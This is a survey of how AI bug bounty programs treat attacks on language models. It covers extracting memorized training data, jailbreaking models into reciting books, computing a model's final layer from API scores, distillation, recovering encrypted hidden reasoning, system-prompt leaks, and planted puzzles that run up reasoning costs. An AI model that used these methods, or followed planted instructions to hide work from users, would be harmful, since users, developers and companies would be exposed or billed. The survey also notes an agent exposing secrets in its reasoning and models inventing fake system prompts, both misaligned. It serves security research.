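An attacker who hijacks an assistant gets data that its user has stored or opened. A language model can also reveal text about people who have never used it, because it memorizes some of the web pages, books and code in its training data. In its one-year review, Google named the theft of training data alongside prompt injection as a new class of bug, and Microsoft and Meta also list it in their rules. But the programs treat text that was once public differently, and almost all the text that researchers have proved they recovered was once public.

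### Why models memorize text

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token in an enormous collection of text. Memorizing a passage lets the model predict it best, so training rewards some memorization. Repetition makes memorization more likely. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that passages with many copies in the data were easier to recover, and that larger models tended to recite more. The paper estimated that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, uses about 10% of its capacity to store text it can reproduce word for word.

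Companies then train the model to act as a chatbot and refuse some requests, which hides the memorized text without removing it. When the researchers prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, with random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long passages copied from the web. For a similar OpenAI model without the conversational training, the figure was at least 0.85%.

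### How extraction differs from other leaks

To show extraction, a researcher has to get text out of the model and prove it was in the training data. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text as a substitute. They counted an output as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, matched this text exactly. They chose that length by comparing the datasets with news articles written after the datasets were created. Apart from quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

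In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and learns only whether it was in the training set. This can still be a serious leak. If a company trained a model on a cancer clinic's files, anyone who can show that a person's file was among them learns something about that person's health. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and postcode, and uses the model to work out the rest.

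Google's 2023 criteria describe training-data extraction as "also called membership inference", which confuses two different attacks. The criteria accept only attacks that reconstruct a training item, so a researcher who proved that a file was in the training data without recovering it would presumably earn nothing. Microsoft rates each kind of attack separately, according to how confidential the data is.

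| Attack | What the attacker learns | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data reconstruction | The text of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference | A missing detail of a record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of records in some group | Moderate | Low | Low |
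| Input extraction | What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Input extraction leaks one user's text to another and does not depend on memorization. Microsoft's category covers cases where the attacker gets that text through the model. The Meta AI flaw that exposed other people's prompts was a missing ownership check on a server, so Microsoft would rate a similar flaw as ordinary information disclosure.

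### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

The best-known extraction began by accident. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' account for general readers, Milad Nasr was working on an unrelated paper on July 11, 2023 when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if prompted to say "poem poem poem". Nearly three weeks later, the team compared some of this output with a public dataset and realized that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data.

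The attack was to ask ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. It would repeat the word several hundred times and then switch to other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the web. Repeating "company" produced training data over 164 times more often than repeating "know", and only words that the model handles as a single token worked at all. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token affects the model much like the marker that separates documents during training, so the model continues as if it were starting a new document.

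The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered over 10,000 different passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, gives the count as 27,171. The longest was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. Others included complete poems, computer code, a bitcoin address and an email signature with someone's contact details.

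The 2023 paper reports that 16.9% of the outputs tested contained memorized personal information. The researchers labeled 15,000 outputs and looked up the personal details they found in their web data. They looked for names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses as well as phone numbers, so the figure probably overstates how many outputs contained anything private. The 2025 version counted only phone numbers and email addresses, using software that recognizes their format, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%).

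The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the usual 90 days. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the problem. Soon after publication, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out that OpenAI's terms did not mention repeated words, though they prohibited "automated or programmatic" extraction of data.

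The researchers distinguish between patching an exploit and fixing the underlying vulnerability. A company can easily block prompts that repeat a word, but the model still contains the memorized text, and someone may find another way to extract it. The companies make much the same argument against paying for jailbreaks. In this case, though, the researchers gave OpenAI a specific attack to block, which it did. They also believe nobody had noticed the weakness before, even though about a hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week. A company with a bounty program would normally want such a report, whether or not it could fix the deeper problem.

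### Later results on commercial models

The other way was to use OpenAI's own fine-tuning product, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples in which the prompt was the first few words of a text and the correct response was the whole text. This undid much of the chatbot training. The share of outputs with memorized text rose from 0.3% to as much as 23.7%, and the fine-tuning cost about $3. The same method worked on GPT-4, which the repeated-word attack had not affected, for about $30.

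Fine-tuning also let the researchers look for particular documents. Given the beginning of an excerpt from a published book, the model reproduced at least the next 50 tokens exactly in about 4% of cases. The researchers think this attack is harder to patch, because OpenAI would have to significantly change a feature that customers use. They also tried the repeated-word attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $113 of queries yielded text from only 23 training documents.

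*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more until it refused, it reached the end, or they had used a fixed number of queries. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request, with swapped letters and shuffled words, until one worked. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

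| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The percentages count only long stretches of nearly identical text, so they are unlikely to include coincidental matches. But Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against treating the results as a ranking. They also chose mostly books they already knew another model had memorized well. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced almost all of two of those books and of two others that are out of copyright.

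The researchers reported the method to the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app, though the researchers do not link this to their report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, which may reproduce more or less memorized text than the ones tested.

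### One phone number, five programs

Suppose a piano teacher put her mobile number on a neighborhood website in 2015, and the site closed a few years later. A researcher now gets a chatbot to recite the old page, including the teacher's name and number, and reports it. The programs would probably rule as follows.

| Program | What decides the case | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 criteria | Whether the item is "sensitive, non-public information" | Rejected, because the page was public |
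| Google, 2025 program | Whether this counts as a leak of sensitive data | Unclear |
| Microsoft | How confidential the training data is | Low if public, Important if confidential |
| Meta | Whether there is a privacy or security issue with its model | Eligible, at Meta's discretion |
| OpenAI | Whether the output has an impact beyond a model safety issue | Probably rejected |
| Anthropic | Whether this is an issue with the model's response | Probably rejected |

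Google's abuse program still used the 2023 wording in March 2025. Another program opened that October, and the lists of qualifying flaws that SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine published for it do not mention training data. The closest category is a leak of sensitive information without the user's approval, and Google's example of data theft, as reported by OODA Loop, is an attack on someone's email. The category doesn't clearly fit the piano teacher, who may never have used a Google product. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Google's list is not exhaustive, so a researcher could still argue that extracting her number qualifies.

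Microsoft's bounty pays for flaws rated Moderate or higher, so a report rated Low would probably earn nothing. If the page was in the training data of one of the OpenAI models that Copilot uses, Microsoft would send the researcher to OpenAI, which would judge the report under its own rules.

Meta's rules are the most favorable to the researcher. Extracting training data is the only language-model flaw that Meta (2025) names, and the scope does not require the data to be secret. However, Meta's list of things it does not consider bugs includes public information, such as "anything you've shared publicly". If the teacher had put her number in a public Facebook post, Meta could reject the report more easily.

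The rulings for OpenAI and Anthropic are inferences from their general exclusions. OpenAI's security bounty would require a further security impact, and the recited number has no obvious one. Its safety bounty covers OpenAI's own proprietary information, which the number is not. Anthropic could treat the recited page as an issue with a model's response. To argue otherwise, a researcher could cite the dispute over Claude's file uploads, in which Anthropic confirmed that data theft is in scope, but that attack took files from a user's account.

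### When public information is still private

The companies have a reasonable argument for excluding public text. If anyone can find a phone number with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it exposes the number's owner very little, especially when the owner wants people to have it, as a restaurant does. A researcher could also produce thousands of such reports for a few hundred dollars.

The piano teacher's number is different because the site has closed and most people could no longer find the number. She could have asked the site's owner to take the page down, but she cannot delete the model's copy and may not know it exists. She also gave the number to local parents who wanted lessons, not to anyone who might type her name into a chatbot. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* called what ChatGPT had memorized "sensitive private information",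 although much of the recovered text came from ordinary websites.

Whether Meta treats a detail as personal information depends on the context. It lists a person's gender as public information on Facebook, but in its rules for advertising tools, gender and phone numbers are personal information. A researcher who can discover such details about the people in an advertiser's audience can earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

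Google's 2023 criteria do not specify whether an item must have been non-public when Google collected it or when the researcher reports it. The date of the report would be the better standard. OpenAI already applies a similar test to jailbreaks, excluding information that is "easily findable via search engines". Applied to personal data, this test would reject the restaurant's number and accept the teacher's. Reviewers could usually apply it in a few minutes, though a number that remains only in a web archive would still be hard to judge.

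### Telling memory from a guess

A phone number is far too short for the 50-token test, so a reviewer has to consider how easily the model could have guessed it. A model that can link the teacher to her town may get the area code and the next three digits right without having memorized her number. A guess at the last four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so one correct number is fairly good evidence of memorization. But if a researcher asked for 10,000 people's numbers and the model guessed the last four digits each time, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 63%. The researcher therefore has to report the failed attempts too. Email addresses are easier to guess, because many employers build them from a person's first and last names.

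The prompt can also reveal the answer. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes the objection that hidden cues in prompts may inflate estimates of memorization. If the researcher supplies the teacher's name and the first half of her number, the model has to produce much less from memory. A chatbot with web search could also have looked the number up, so the researcher needs to turn search off.

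The evidence is stronger if the surrounding text also matches the source. If the model outputs two sentences about piano lessons before the number, and they match an archived copy of the page, coincidence is very unlikely. In the 2023 study, about a fifth of the outputs tested appeared to contain personal information, and the researchers found those details in their web data in 85.8% of those cases. The rest may have been invented, or may have been real details from pages the researchers did not have.

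Requiring an exact match can miss text that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that a model had essentially no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. Google's 2023 criteria require "verbatim" training examples, while Microsoft accepts a "sufficiently accurate copy". Microsoft's wording is better for prose, since a novel with one wrong word is still recognizable. For phone numbers the two standards are equivalent, because a number with one wrong digit would not reach the same person.

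Staff who try to reproduce a finding can also reach the wrong conclusion. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had recited, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to finish them. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, while a similar model without conversational training completed 75%. A reviewer who tested ChatGPT in this natural way would have wrongly concluded that it had not memorized most of the passages.

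Google's exclusion of public items makes it hard to prove that a leak qualifies. Researchers usually prove that text came from the training data by finding it on the web, but this also shows that the text is public, so Google can reject the report. If the text is private, they have nothing to compare it with. A researcher could instead put a random string in a private document and check whether a later model can reproduce it, but that works only if the company trains on such documents. It would be simpler for Google to search its training data for the reported text, which an outsider cannot do.

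### Copyrighted text

Google's 2023 criteria also exclude "findings in which products return content appearing to be copyright-protected", and direct people to a separate channel for content issues. The March 2025 rules kept the exclusion. If Ahmed and colleagues had asked Google for a reward when they reported that Gemini would output most of a *Harry Potter* novel, Google could have rejected the claim because the book is copyrighted or because its text is not secret.

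It makes sense to keep copyright decisions away from security reviewers. Whether a recited passage infringes copyright depends on its length, whether the company had a license and what exceptions the law allows, and the courts have not settled these questions. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US judgments that found training on books can be fair use, a legal exception to copyright. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not presented compelling evidence of models reproducing their books. A German court has ruled that a song or book memorized inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that decision was under appeal when the paper appeared. If a company paid for reports of recited books, its opponents in court might use those reports as evidence against it.

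But the exclusion also discards useful security information. A method that makes a model recite a novel may also make it recite a private document, and a novel is much safer to test on. Under the 2023 criteria, a researcher must recover somebody's sensitive, non-public data to be paid. Google could instead accept a passage from a well-known book as proof that an extraction method works, and leave the copyright question to its lawyers. Researchers could even avoid copyrighted text altogether, as Ahmed and colleagues did by releasing their full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are both out of copyright in the United States.

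## Copying model weights, hidden reasoning and system prompts

The most valuable thing an attacker can take from the company running a model is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which determine its output. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without paying for access and without the company's filters.

Read literally, the victim test would exclude this theft, because it asks about harm to other users. Google and Microsoft both make room for the company as the victim. Microsoft has a separate entry for model theft in its severity table, and one entry in Google's 2023 criteria refers to "Google or user harm". But a company could describe almost any unwelcome use of its product as harm to itself, so the rules also have to specify which losses count as security flaws. Researchers report four main kinds of finding:

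- A thief downloads the stored weight files, for example from a badly configured storage account.
- An attacker calculates some of the weights from the model's answers.
- A competitor trains its own model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation.
- A user gets the model to reveal text that the company hides, such as its system prompt or the reasoning it wrote before answering.

Companies can treat the theft of stored model files like any other break-in. "Model extraction" is a more ambiguous term because it can mean copying what a model does or recovering its parameters or architecture. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' work, distinguishes the two. Piao and colleagues found that most policies with a position on model extraction accept reports of it, but this does not show how many would accept a report that somebody had trained an imitation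 of a model.

### Calculating a layer from the answers

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an ordinary customer could calculate part of a commercial language model. The attack depends on the last step in producing a token. Earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities.

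The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Those 4,096 numbers determine the scores of all 32,000 tokens, so the scores cannot vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a hidden vector of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its final layer scores token A with the first number, B with the second, C with their sum, and D with twice the first minus the second.

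| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can work out that the third prompt's scores equal the second prompt's scores plus twice the first's. However many prompts the attacker tries, each new row of scores will be a combination of the first two rows. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning it has two independent rows, so the hidden vector must have two numbers.

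For a large model, the attacker finds the rank with a singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data varies in each independent direction. In the example, the three singular values are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Two of them are not zero, so the rank is two. In a real model, rounding errors make the later values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one value to the next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For five of the models, the size they found was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

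The same calculation recovers the final layer's weight matrix, W, "up to" a linear transformation, which means the attacker gets W multiplied by an unknown square matrix, G. If each prompt's scores form a column of a matrix Q, then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The decomposition splits Q into UΣVᵀ, and UΣ equals W·G. The attacker cannot determine G from the scores because different weights can produce the same scores. For example, if the tiny model doubled its hidden numbers and halved every weight in its final layer, its scores would not change.

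Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every token's score. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that normally came first. They could then subtract the bias to calculate how far each token's original score was from the top token's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding only the size of the hidden vector takes fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the vector has numbers.

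| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests in advance, and it confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two dimensions for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers deleted the data they had collected.

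An attacker who had only the final layer would still be far from having a working copy of the model. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that layer holds about 131 million of 7 billion weights, or just under 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it and acknowledged that knowing the final layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. But the hidden dimension gives competitors a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google usually keep secret.

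OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense the researchers suggested is to refuse requests that use the bias and the log-probabilities together, since the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. This doesn't require retraining the model, but customers lose a feature that some of them use.

### Whether the leak is a bug

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They used the same public API to estimate, for under $1,000, that the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo was about 4,096. OpenAI had asked the other team to withhold this kind of figure.

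Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature. Each model has a different set of scores it can produce, and customers could use this signature to check which model a company is serving, or whether the company has changed it without telling them. The researchers also found no obvious way to fix the leak without changing the model's architecture or making the API less useful.

This is a good argument for giving customers some way to verify a model, but a weaker one against treating the leak as a vulnerability, because a number the company kept secret has still been exposed, even if someone else benefits. The benefit to customers matters more when deciding how severe the leak is, and whether the company should remove the feature or just make the attack expensive.

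According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time if the API answers a certain kind of query. This means the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger. The theorem covers a class of models, and an attack on a commercial product could still be far too expensive.

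### How the rules treat partial and approximate copies

Some of the rulings below are inferences from the programs' wording.

| Finding | Google, 2023 criteria | Microsoft, 2026 classification | OpenAI, 2026 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weight files | In scope if the model is confidential | Ordinary information disclosure | Probably a matter for the security bounty |
| One layer calculated from answers | Excluded unless exact | Model theft, Critical if confidential | Possibly "other OpenAI proprietary information" |
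| Imitation trained on answers | Excluded | Critical only if "functionally equivalent" | Not listed |
| Hidden reasoning | Not listed | Not listed | In scope for the safety bounty |
| System prompt | In scope only if it contains sensitive information | Not a vulnerability | Unclear |

Google accepted only attacks that extracted the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model, and it excluded imprecise extraction. Carlini and colleagues recovered one exact fact about the architecture and a layer that was correct only up to an unknown transformation. A strict reviewer could have rejected this, even though Google changed its API because of it. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and were unlikely to be seeking a bounty, but an outsider with the same finding would have had reason to worry about rejection.

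Google presumably wanted to exclude guesses and imitations. It could have done so by accepting any confidential parameter that a researcher recovers to a stated accuracy, which its staff can check against the real model. Microsoft comes closer to this by defining model theft as the ability to "infer or extract the architecture or weights" and requiring sufficient confidence or accuracy, so a report about one layer has a reasonable chance of qualifying.

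The rewards are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Google's 2025 program pays up to $5,000 for model theft, a quarter of its top base reward, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. A break-in that reached the stored files would presumably fall under Google's general program, because it need not involve prompting the model. In Microsoft's Copilot bounty, a critical flaw that reveals information through the model's answers earns up to $8,000, while one that reveals it by ordinary means earns up to $12,000. Microsoft also sends reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so its Critical rating for model theft may rarely lead to a Copilot payment. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists its highest reward, $15,000, for extracting or deducing a model's weights and architecture.

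Microsoft's example of model theft is an attacker who uses only the model's answers to create a "functionally equivalent copy". Carlini and colleagues use that phrase for a copy that matches the original on every possible input. Distillation would not qualify in this strict sense, because it normally aims only to do as well as the original on one kind of task, which is much easier. If Microsoft instead means a model that performs about as well, every successful imitator is evidence of a Critical vulnerability, even when the service worked as designed. The strict reading fits better because Microsoft's definition concerns architecture and weights.

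### Distillation as a breach of terms

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models, a technique called distillation. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also reported the alleged breach of terms. Anthropic called distillation in general "widely used and legitimate", since companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

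Google had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reports that Google called this "model extraction" and considered it intellectual property theft, a position the article describes as "somewhat loaded". A single campaign sent the 100,000 prompts in various languages other than English. But under Google's 2023 criteria, a researcher who reported such a clone would not have earned a bounty, because the attacker had not extracted the exact weights.

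The two positions are compatible, since a company can suffer a serious loss without having a flaw that a bounty hunter could usefully report. A customer who asks Gemini a question and saves the answer bypasses no permission check. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a traffic-monitoring problem, because each query looks plausible and the suspicious pattern appears only over many requests. Only the company has the records needed to see that pattern.

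Defenses also tend to work only partly. Some alter the model's answers to make them worse training material, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that earlier methods left visible traces, which an imitator could filter out. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test for six attacks and ten defenses because differing conditions made the results of previous studies hard to compare. The test included attackers who reword the protected answers before training on them. A bounty report that imitation is possible would add little to this research.

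A researcher could still find a specific flaw that makes distillation easier. For example, distilling a model through thousands of fraudulent accounts requires a way past the checks on new accounts and automated use. A researcher who found a way to open accounts in bulk could qualify for a reward under the account-integrity category of OpenAI's safety bounty, but using those accounts to train an imitation would break the terms.

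*Hiding in Plain Sight* notes that US legislative proposals also target distillation, the extraction of capabilities from closed models, which can let foreign companies get around export controls on computing power. Such laws would suit deliberate copying by a competitor better than a bounty does.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but companies usually show the user only a summary, partly because the full text is good training material for imitators. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment with a small open model that had learned from a larger model's visible answers. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 68.4% to 76.0% when its training also included reasoning that the experimenters had guessed from the larger model's answers and summaries.

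OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also send the full reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form. The software returns the encrypted block with the next request, so the company does not have to store it. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports that he could not read or alter these blocks, but that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a block from one account in a conversation on another. In one test, a social security number from the first session appeared in the second, although he had not asked for it.

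Green reported this to both companies' bug bounties, together with a way to infer secrets from how long a model spends reasoning. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might add a warning for developers. Green thought that decision was mostly fair. He had tried to make a model reveal reasoning it had been told to withhold, and it mostly refused.

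In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues published a way to recover encrypted reasoning from a company's strongest models. They passed it to a weaker model from the same company, which was easier to prompt into writing it out. This worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had no original text for comparison, so they could not prove that every word was right, but the length of the recovered text closely tracked the number of reasoning tokens each company had billed. They estimated that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost about $720.

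The flaw also exposed users' secrets. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, and these logs can include the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and found sensitive information in the hidden reasoning of 328. Real users' sessions contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some users had apparently removed a secret from the visible text without knowing that the encrypted block still contained it. In other cases, a user asked an agent to clean up a session, and the agent listed the secrets in its reasoning while working out what to delete.

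Anthropic's response to Green was defensible given his evidence. He had shown that blocks worked in the wrong account, but not that an attacker could use this to learn anything valuable. Still, the defect he reported was clear and easy to repair, unlike some of the harmless-looking steps in EchoLeak. He and the later team recommended making each block work only in its original account or conversation, a conventional change to the encryption. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already a partial exception in July, since no other Claude model could read its reasoning. A small reward for Green's report would have been reasonable, and an early repair could have protected the users whose passwords were in public logs.

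After Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings, all the providers acknowledged them, and the same attacks stopped working.

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts model output that returns "proprietary information related to reasoning", which seems to cover this attack even if it harms only OpenAI. It probably does not cover reasoning that an imitator reconstructs from the published summaries, because the original model never output that text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on such reconstructions improved. As with weights, OpenAI would pay a bounty for recovering what it had hidden, but would deal with a useful approximation under its terms of use.

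Those terms can also discourage research that the bounty invites. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studied how to extract hidden reasoning but tested only open models, because major providers restrict reverse engineering and training competing models on their outputs. This may have been more cautious than necessary, since a researcher can report leaked reasoning without training anything on it. OpenAI could clarify this by listing the tests it permits in the bounty rules.

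### System prompts

Users have extracted system prompts from chatbots for years. Microsoft excludes reports of this, whether someone extracts the prompt "by interacting with the service or otherwise", and the exclusion covers one of John Russell's findings. Google's 2023 criteria accepted prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. 0DIN lists a $100 reward for it, the lowest on its list, but marks the category as not applicable for every model it names.

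The low value placed on leaked system prompts makes sense in most cases, because the model can read the prompt and no developer can guarantee that it will never repeat the text. A competitor might learn how a company words its instructions, but the leak doesn't expose the model's weights or users' data. If the operator has put a password in the prompt, the best fix is to remove it.

Green's timing experiment shows that instructing a model to keep a secret is not enough to protect it. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then asked the model to do a long calculation if one bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0, and to give the same visible answer either way. The model did so, and its response time revealed the bit. Green could recover a longer secret by repeating this for each bit.

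Reviewers also have to check that a supposedly leaked system prompt is real. Green concluded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had no system prompt of their own when he used them through their APIs, yet both generated replies saying that they had one, and would generate a plausible fake if he kept asking. The company can check quickly by comparing the reported text with the actual prompt, which the researcher cannot see.

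Google's rule is better than Microsoft's because it depends on what the attacker learned. If a prompt contains a working key to a customer database, the key is dangerous however the attacker got it. A researcher could presumably still report the key to Microsoft as a way into the database, but would have to show what it gives access to, and might hesitate to try someone else's key. Under Google's wording, the researcher can report the key without trying it.

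## Prompts that exhaust computing capacity

Companies charge developers for a model's reasoning even when it is hidden from them. An attacker who plants a puzzle on a web page that the model reads can run up a developer's bill while the application's users still get correct answers. Bounty programs usually exclude denial-of-service attacks, which traditionally flood a product with traffic until it stops working. That exclusion fits less well when one short piece of text causes the damage.

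### Why a short request can be expensive

A model has to run again for every token it writes, so a ten-word question that needs a long answer takes much more computation than one that needs a one-word answer. Each run also uses all the earlier text, so long conversations take more computation. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they start the answer.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that reads a Wikipedia article to answer what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 reasoning tokens to work out that nobody has. After the researchers added a math problem to the article, it used 10,624. The table applies the prices listed in the paper for GPT-5.5 Pro ($60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens) and assumes an article of 7,500 tokens, about the average in the researchers' tests.

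| | Ordinary article | Article with planted problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the article | $0.45 | $0.47 | 1.0 |
| Hidden reasoning | $0.10 | $2.87 | 27.7 |
| Total | $0.55 | $3.34 | 6.0 |

The visible answer adds about a cent in both cases. The total cost rises by a much smaller factor than the reasoning does, because the developer also pays for the article.

Agents add to the computation because the application usually resends everything their tools have returned so far with each call to the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the total input in *Persistent Billable State*. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool returns T tokens, then N calls to the model process N·P + T·N(N−1)/2 input tokens. With P = 1,000 and T = 2,000, doubling the number of calls from ten to twenty quadruples the input from 100,000 tokens to 400,000.

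### From sponge examples to planted puzzles

Researchers studied this kind of attack before chatbots became popular. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that two inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of time and energy. They called the more demanding inputs sponge examples. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples increased energy use and delay about thirtyfold in language models whose internals the attackers could inspect. One input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

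Finding sponge examples without access to a model's internals can take a very long time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that attackers usually search by trial and error, and each trial takes longer as their inputs get better at slowing the target.

Kumar and colleagues needed only a problem written in ordinary language to make a model reason for a long time. They found that the problems that produce the longest reasoning are not always the ones people find hardest. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suspect that models keep going when they can check many small steps and go back to correct them. The researchers mostly used Markov decision processes, which are planning problems that require many such steps.

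They then had a language model write variations and kept the ones that produced the most reasoning. The planted text also had to keep the user from noticing. In the Mars example, it included instructions not to mention the problem and to work the word "true" into the answer if the result was above 7 and "false" otherwise. The model had to solve the problem to choose the word, and the user saw only slightly odd wording.

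Kumar and colleagues tested a general version of the attack on nine models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens four of them used on two sets of factual questions.

| Model | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 160 | 7,440 (46×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 150 | 2,940 (20×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 (13×) | 160 | 6,120 (39×) |
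| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 (5×) | 140 | 2,870 (20×) |

The 46-fold increase mostly reflects how little reasoning the SQuAD questions normally need. The attack added about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning on both question sets. Accuracy changed by no more than five percentage points for these four models. The researchers call this a slowdown attack, although they mainly measure tokens rather than time. Users would generally wait longer too, because a model writes its tokens in sequence.

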